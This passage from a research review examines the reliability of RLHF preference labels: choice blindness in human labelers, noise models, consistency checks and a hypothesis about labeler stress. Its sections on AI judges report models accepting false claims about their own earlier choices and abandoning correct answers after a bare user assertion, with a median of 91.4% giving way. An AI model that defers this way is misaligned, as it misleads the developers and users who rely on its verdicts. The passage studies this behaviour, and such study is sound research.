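Wu acknowledges that the experiment differs from normal labeling. Labelers usually don't have to write reasons, and writing one could make them either more attentive or more willing to accept what the page shows. Professional labeling software often keeps both responses on the screen, which would make a swap much easier to catch. Wu adds that professional labelers may behave differently from Prolific workers, and that 50 people are too few to compare demographic groups.

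### Fifteen AI judges

Wu ran a related test on 15 language models from eight companies, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several Llama models. Each model compared 200 pairs from HH-RLHF, and its first answer stayed in the conversation. The next message took one of three forms:

- In the control condition, it stated the model's choice correctly.
- In the misattribution condition, it calmly thanked the model for preferring the response it had actually rejected.
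- In the pressure condition, it stated the choice correctly, then argued that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider.

Nine of the 15 models caught the misattribution almost every time. Individual models accepted between 0% and 34% of the false statements. Under pressure, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

The models had a much easier task than the human workers. The models could look back at both responses and their own answer, while the workers saw only the rejected response. A person with a transcript of the choice would probably also catch nearly every false statement about it. The results therefore can't show that AI judges monitor their choices better than people do. Wu doesn't claim that they do, and attributes the models' success to shallow text matching.

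To test this explanation, Wu ran a "choice-only" version with the models' earlier reasoning removed from the conversation. Four models then accepted significantly more false statements. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

This shows that some models relied heavily on their written reasons to catch the misattribution. But the name of the condition implies that the choice was still in the conversation. If so, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the misattribution about half the time even with its original choice in context, which looks more like deference than a failure to notice. Text matching also couldn't be the whole explanation in that case, because comparing the original choice with the user's claim would have revealed the contradiction.

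Another experiment shows that models treat an earlier answer differently depending on whose they are told it is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), researchers showed a model an earlier answer before it answered again. The model was biased toward keeping the answer when they presented it as the model's own, but not when they said a different model had written it. The prompt identified whose answer it was, so this effect doesn't require self-knowledge, but a false statement about authorship can evidently change what a model does next.

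Several features of Wu's design make small differences between models hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini classified all the replies, including its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reclassified the misattribution replies, and its labels matched GPT-4o-mini's in 95.8% of cases, but the 4.2% disagreement is larger than the acceptance rates of the best models. Cohere's Command-A lost 31% of its trials to content moderation.

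Wu also classified a model's preference as strong if it matched the human label in HH-RLHF and weak if it didn't. This doesn't measure the strength of the preference, because a model can be very confident that a human label is wrong, and many labels in this dataset are at least doubtful. Showing the model each pair in both orders would have been a better test, since a weak preference is more likely to change with the order.

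### Giving way under pressure

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models are as easily swayed when they judge two answers side by side. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers. For each of eight models, they found questions on which another model had given a conflicting answer. They then presented the conflicting answer in several ways, including:

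- side by side with the model's original answer, with a request to pick the more accurate one
- as a follow-up message from the user, with the full reasoning
- as a follow-up that only asserted the other answer, such as "The answer should be C."

The table shows how often the five models that Wu also tested ended up with the conflicting answer. The averages are for all eight models.

| Model | Side by side | Follow-up with full reasoning | Follow-up with bare assertion |
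|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.7% | 36.5% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.1% | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 86.0% | 97.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.6% | 65.1% | 93.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53.4% | 77.9% | 98.1% |
| Average | 43.6% | 56.1% | 84.5% |

All of the eight models except GPT-4o-mini adopted the conflicting answer more often when it came as a follow-up with full reasoning than when they judged the two answers side by side. The bare assertion, which contained no argument, was the most persuasive of all. Wu's pressure message was also a bare assertion, so a median of 91.4% is about what one would expect from these results.

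Some of the switches were improvements, because about half of the original answers were wrong. But the models also abandoned 75.7% of their correct answers after a bare assertion. In Kim and Khashabi's tests, the share of wrong answers that models replaced exceeded the share of correct answers they abandoned by 24.6 percentage points in side-by-side judging and by 17.1 points after a bare assertion.

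Most AI-generated preference labels come from something like side-by-side judging, where the model sees both responses in one prompt and gives a verdict, with no reply from a user. Wu's pressure result is therefore weak evidence about the quality of those labels. It is more relevant when an AI judge is in a longer exchange, such as when a developer questions its verdict or several models debate which response is better.

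Giving way isn't always a mistake in Wu's experiment, either. HH-RLHF pairs often have no provably right answer, and a user who says the other response is much better has told the model something about their own preferences. An assistant could reasonably take that into account, but a judge that is supposed to represent other people's preferences has less reason to.

Because of a coding error, the pressure test for two of Wu's 15 models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, misstated the model's choice as well as pressing it to change that choice. Wu corrected the error for the other 13. The 15 include older and cheaper models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so current judges could behave differently. Wu notes that whether models accept a false statement might also depend on its wording and on the subject of the pairs.

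### Later work

Nobody seems to have published a replication of Wu's experiment on labelers. The closest later work, Cetoli's *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), is on language models. In it, 19 open-weight models answered 100 simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", software replaced it with an unrelated word or phrase before the model continued. Cetoli tried 101 replacements with every question, and three other language models classified the results by majority vote.

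In fewer than 0.1% of the tampered answers, the model wrote that a word had been replaced. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of the answers included a remark that a word was out of place, and 62% to 97% became incoherent, became repetitive or kept returning to the odd word. When one model was asked for the capital of Australia and a word in its answer was replaced with "canoe", it wrote "Canoeberra" and then corrected itself to "Canberra". Models that commented on the strange word usually attributed it to a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question.

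The words that followed a replacement were less predictable to all 19 models than the words in their normal answers. Cetoli takes this as evidence that the models registered the tampering internally even when they didn't mention it. Similarly, Grassi and colleagues found that people's pupils widened when they saw swapped pictures and said nothing. But Cetoli's result doesn't show that the models recognized interference with their own output, because a nonsensical word would disturb a model's predictions in any text, including text it didn't write.

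A model's failure to mention tampering is also weak evidence of choice blindness. When "canoe" appears in its answer, little points to outside interference, and a typo is a sensible guess. Some of Grassi and colleagues' participants similarly thought they had pressed the wrong key. Cetoli also cites two studies in which researchers altered a model's written reasoning and then asked the model whether anyone had changed it. Detection rates were modest.

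None of this later work tests whether people's preference labels are reliable. Wu proposes having labelers judge the same pairs again, and other methods such as asking how confident they are. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four consistency checks: repeating an item, rewording it, changing the order of the responses, and comparing answers to different items that involve the same value. Unlike a swap, each of these checks gives developers a new judgment to compare with the first.

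## Where the noise literature and the psychology do not meet

Research on label noise and research on choice blindness both raise doubts about preference labels, but they measure different things. Noise studies are about

P(the label names the worse response)

while blindness studies estimate

P(the person doesn't object, given that someone swapped their choice).

The probability that a worker lets a swapped preference pass does not determine the probability that a label is flipped, or vice versa. A developer therefore can't treat the 91% of swaps that Wu's workers let pass as a flip rate and estimate the lost accuracy from a curve of accuracy against flip rate.

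Wu ran both kinds of experiment and calls the manipulation a "swap" in both, but only the reward model experiments changed stored labels. Wu overlooks this difference in arguing that it is "immaterial for the pipeline" whether silent workers noticed, because they produce the same corrupted training signal either way.

The two fields also define error differently. Most noise models assume that one response is truly better, but in the face experiments neither face was the right choice, and the standard was what the person had picked seconds earlier. Noise models also usually treat labels as independent. Johansson and colleagues found that a swap can affect later choices, so if the same happens to labelers, an error could depend on what came before it in the session.

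The table shows how far researchers have studied each kind of corruption. It leaves out differences in taste, where neither label is wrong. A "no" in the table may mean only that the work is hard to find.

| Kind of corruption | Modeled mathematically | Injected in experiments | Measured in people who label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Yes | Yes | Only mixed with other causes of disagreement |
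| Mistakes that are likelier on some pairs | Yes | Yes | Partly, for factual errors |
| A bias that many labelers share | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a leaning in released labels |
| Deliberate tampering | Yes | In a related kind of training | No |
| No preference to report | In outline | Yes, as random labels | In repeated ratings, rarely in choices |
| Answers that depend on wording or layout | In outline | No | Yes, in ratings and a simple game |
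| The labeler's state | Yes | No | Weak evidence on fatigue, none on distress |
| An unnoticed swap of one's own choice | No | Only as ordinary flips | Yes, in 50 paid participants |

Wu tried to connect the last row to training by flipping labels on low-margin pairs, reasoning that people are most susceptible to choice blindness when a choice is close. But Wu's evidence for this comes from the AI judges and relies on a doubtful measure of how strong their preferences were, so the flips simulate a pattern that nobody has measured in labelers.

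### Cognitive bias in earlier surveys

AI researchers had listed cognitive bias as a concern before Wu's experiments, usually without evidence from people labeling AI responses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) has one sentence on it, supported by a single citation: cognitive biases, common misconceptions and false memories can affect label quality. The paper also notes that annotators' mistakes can be correlated, for example when instructions to avoid certain content lead many of them to prefer evasive answers.

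The survey classes simple human mistakes as "tractable", meaning that developers could address them without abandoning RLHF, though it calls the classification marginal. It suggests better working conditions and quality checks, but also lists "precisely how biases harm the quality of feedback" among the open questions. It is hard to know how well quality checks would work when the effects of bias are unclear. Casper and colleagues class a related problem as fundamental: people's preferences depend on context and change over time, so they are hard to represent with a reward function.

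The evidence on difficult tasks is more direct. In one study, people checking AI-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, despite having unlimited time. This shows that evaluators make mistakes, but it doesn't identify a cognitive bias as the cause.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) devotes a subsection to psychology. It covers constructed preferences, framing, anchoring, fatigue and question order, relying mostly on psychology and on reviews of recommender systems. Its main example from language models is Hosking and colleagues' finding that people favor assertive answers over factual ones.

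The survey also reports agreement rates from an early OpenAI project in which people picked the best of four responses. Researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the paid labelers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Random choices would have matched 25% of the time. Any of the effects in the survey could have contributed to the gap between researchers and labelers.

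In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 141 papers and derived seven qualities of good feedback. Their table lists "cognitive bias" under "unbiasedness", with one citation. They expect the biases known from psychology to show up in human feedback, and they note that bias is hard to measure without a reference. Their best-supported example is that people give more positive than negative ratings. That bias matters less for preference labels, because every comparison without a tie has one winner and one loser.

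None of the three surveys mentions choice blindness where it discusses bias. This is consistent with Wu's statement that choice blindness "has never been applied" to human annotators or AI judges in RLHF, but doesn't confirm it. Alongside the claim, Wu cites the survey by Casper and colleagues and a 2016 research agenda that predates the current method of RLHF. Neither could show that nobody had run such a test by 2026. The claim is plausible but narrow, since psychologists had already swapped people's answers to written moral and political questions.

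### Can a richer noise model absorb these effects?

One response to the psychology is to add parameters to the statistical model, giving each labeler a reliability and each item its own effect, and to estimate them all from the data. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the usual version for labelers, which adds a rationality parameter to the Bradley-Terry formula for each labeler. Horter and colleagues also added this parameter, but set it for each label. If the true gap between two responses is 1, a labeler with a value of 2 picks the better one 88% of the time, and a labeler with a value of 0.1 picks it 52% of the time. In principle, this handles a labeler with no preferences at all, because their choices get little weight in training.

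This parameter is harder to estimate. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study that estimated it from people's feedback on a task where the researchers already knew the right values, but note that most tasks offer no such check.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer noise models exist but argue that different kinds of answer need different treatment. If a labeler had no preference, the developer should drop the label or give it less weight. If the labeler constructed a preference on the spot, the developer should improve the question and interpret the answer with caution. For a misreading, the developer should improve the interface or the screening. Genuine preferences should stay in the training data, even unusual ones. They argue that a single scale of noisiness fails to distinguish an answer that contains no information from one that is informative as long as the wording stays fixed.

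Suppose labelers split evenly on two pairs of responses. On the first pair, everyone clicks at random. On the second, 90% choose A when the question is "Which response is better?" and 10% choose A when it is "Which would you rather receive?", and half of the labels come from each wording. A reward model fitted without the wording as an input estimates a reward gap of zero between A and B for both pairs. With the wording as an input, the estimated gap is still zero for the first pair, but for the second it is 2.2 under the first question and −2.2 under the second.

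A richer model can tell the two situations apart if the dataset records the wording. The strongest argument for separate treatment is that such a model still can't determine which wording expresses what the developer wants. The claim that noise models can't represent the difference is weaker. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues themselves propose a model in which a person's hidden preference can be one response, the other or absent, and they suggest weighting each annotator's labels by a reliability score. Both sides would add parameters, but they disagree in practice about whether to collect the extra judgments needed to estimate and interpret them.

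The appendix assumes that people with a real preference answer equivalent questions the same way almost every time, and it treats a repeat rate near 50% as a likely sign of non-attitudes. But someone with a weak preference, who picks A in 75% of contexts, would give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A sincere labeler who judged many close pairs could therefore look much like one who didn't care.

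An analysis of how much each person's PluriHarms ratings varied within a theme gives some idea of which parameters would help a label-noise model. After accounting for personal traits, differences between annotators made up about 11% of the remaining variance and differences between themes about 51%, with the rest unexplained. A single reliability score per labeler would miss most of this variation. However, ratings may vary more in some themes simply because those themes contain a wider range of mild and severe prompts.

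### Inattention and cost

Ghafouri and colleagues present evidence against inattention as a simpler explanation for inconsistent answers. The people who gave such answers had passed attention checks and answered consistently on clear items, and inconsistency varies with wording and content.

Their data count against random clicking. Random clicks should produce large rating gaps about equally often on every pair of equivalent prompts, but the nuclear reactor prompts produced them almost five times as often as the Goldman Sachs questions. Random clicking could therefore explain at most about a fifth of the large gaps on the reactor prompts. The data don't rule out skimming, which would distort ratings more on a dense technical prompt than on a simple question. Passing an attention check shows only that someone was attentive at that moment.

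Another objection is that checking consistency takes too much extra labeling. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that repeating items adds only 5% in their example, where five people label 2,000 items each and repeat 100 of them. If 100 people shared the same work, each would repeat only five items, well below the recommended minimum of 15 to 20. Even 20 repeats would leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on the estimate of one person's consistency. Repeats are therefore more useful for estimating the consistency of a whole dataset than for deciding which labelers to drop.

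The cheap plan also doesn't settle the dispute about noise models because, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, repeating items isn't enough to show whether a preference is absent or unstable. To tell the two apart, they recommend adding reworded versions of some items, which brings the extra cost to 15–25%. They leave open how much checking is needed to improve the data and how much the problem affects trained models.

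### A hypothesis about labelers' working conditions

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, by Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk, proposes that a labeler's emotional state can bias their preferences. They suggest that people who work under sustained stress, or who read distressing material for long periods, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. This is a hypothesis, and they have no data on it. Most of the evidence they cite on working conditions comes from content moderation, and they acknowledge little direct evidence about people who compare responses.

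Their formula mixes labels made in two states. Let p be the chance that a labeler prefers response A in an ordinary state, let δ be the change in that chance under stress, and let f be the share of labels made under stress. The chance across all labels is

(1 − f)p + f(p + δ) = p + fδ

If stress affects 20% of labels and raises the preference for response A by 15 percentage points in those labels, a pair that would have split evenly splits 53 to 47. Collecting more labels doesn't bring the figure back to 50%, because stress affects the same share of the new labels. Averaging would remove the effect only if some labelers' states pushed them toward A and others' pushed them equally far away from it.

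Averaging over many labelers does not remove the effect if stress pushes their choices in a consistent direction, even when their states are unrelated. Shared conditions, such as a common employer or schedule, make the shift harder to detect. The paper gives the example of 1,000 labelers in groups of 200, whose answers have a correlation of 0.1 within each group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent labelers. This would raise the margin of error on a single pair from about three points, roughly the size of the shift, to about 14 points, which would easily hide it.

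The reward model would learn a reward gap of 0.12 from the 53% figure. Policy training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ = 0.1, the odds would more than triple. But a weak penalty magnifies every other reward gap in the same way, so the bias would matter most when the reward model otherwise scores two responses about equally.

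Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- Labelers' preference for unconditional support grows with their exposure to distressing content.
- The supportive style is strongest in responses to prompts about trauma or loneliness, and weakest in responses to neutral questions.
- Models trained on labels from people in different working conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- On prompts about distress, affected models offer more validation relative to suggestions or referrals.
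- On borderline safety prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models engage supportively more often and give fewer formulaic refusals.

Only the prediction about exposure can be tested directly on labelers, and that requires records that companies keep private. Testing the predictions about differences between models requires models whose labelers are known to have worked in different conditions. Anyone can test the prediction about trauma and neutral prompts on public models, but a positive result would be weak evidence, because well-designed assistants should also sound more supportive to a grieving user than to someone asking for a train timetable.

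The planned pilot study would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, on 200 prompts. GPT-4o rated the comparisons newly generated to train that model. The pilot could therefore show whether the proposed style measures work, but it couldn't show that a human labeler's state had any effect, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge.

### Records that public datasets lack

Researchers can't test most of these ideas on existing data because the common datasets record too little about how people made their choices. The following records would help:

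| Record | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| The same pair judged twice by the same person | Do labelers repeat their choices? |
| An anonymous code for each labeler | Do people differ steadily from each other, or does each person vary? |
| The position of each response on the screen | Do labelers favor one side? |
| The time and duration of each choice | Do choices change over a session? |
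| The exact question, with some variation in wording | Do equivalent questions get the same answer? |

Ghafouri and colleagues write that datasets more widely used than PRISM and PluriHarms lack the repeats, varied wordings or timing data needed to measure non-attitudes. By contrast, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* states that timestamps are often available, while labeler codes are unreliable. Neither paper gives a count by dataset, and they may refer to different datasets. HH-RLHF would be of little use for either paper's purposes. It stores each pair as a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, so it doesn't show which one appeared on the left.

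One missing record can make another much less useful. Suppose a dataset has timestamps but no labeler codes, and labels made late in the day favor comforting responses. The labelers may have become tired or distressed, or different people may have taken over in the afternoon. With labeler codes, researchers could rule out a change of people, but the later prompts might still have been sadder, or a new model might have written warmer responses. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign prompts and responses to times at random. Metz and colleagues recommend that labeling interfaces record such contextual factors alongside the feedback.

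Even a dataset with all these records couldn't reveal choice blindness, because detecting it requires showing labelers swapped choices and seeing whether they notice. A modest extension of Wu's experiment could test whether missing swaps is related to label quality. Each worker would see some swapped choices, then later rejudge other pairs they had already labeled. If workers who missed swaps repeated their original choices as often as workers who caught them, a missed swap would be little evidence about a labeler's reliability. The study would need far more than 50 people, since only 11 of Wu's workers caught any swaps.
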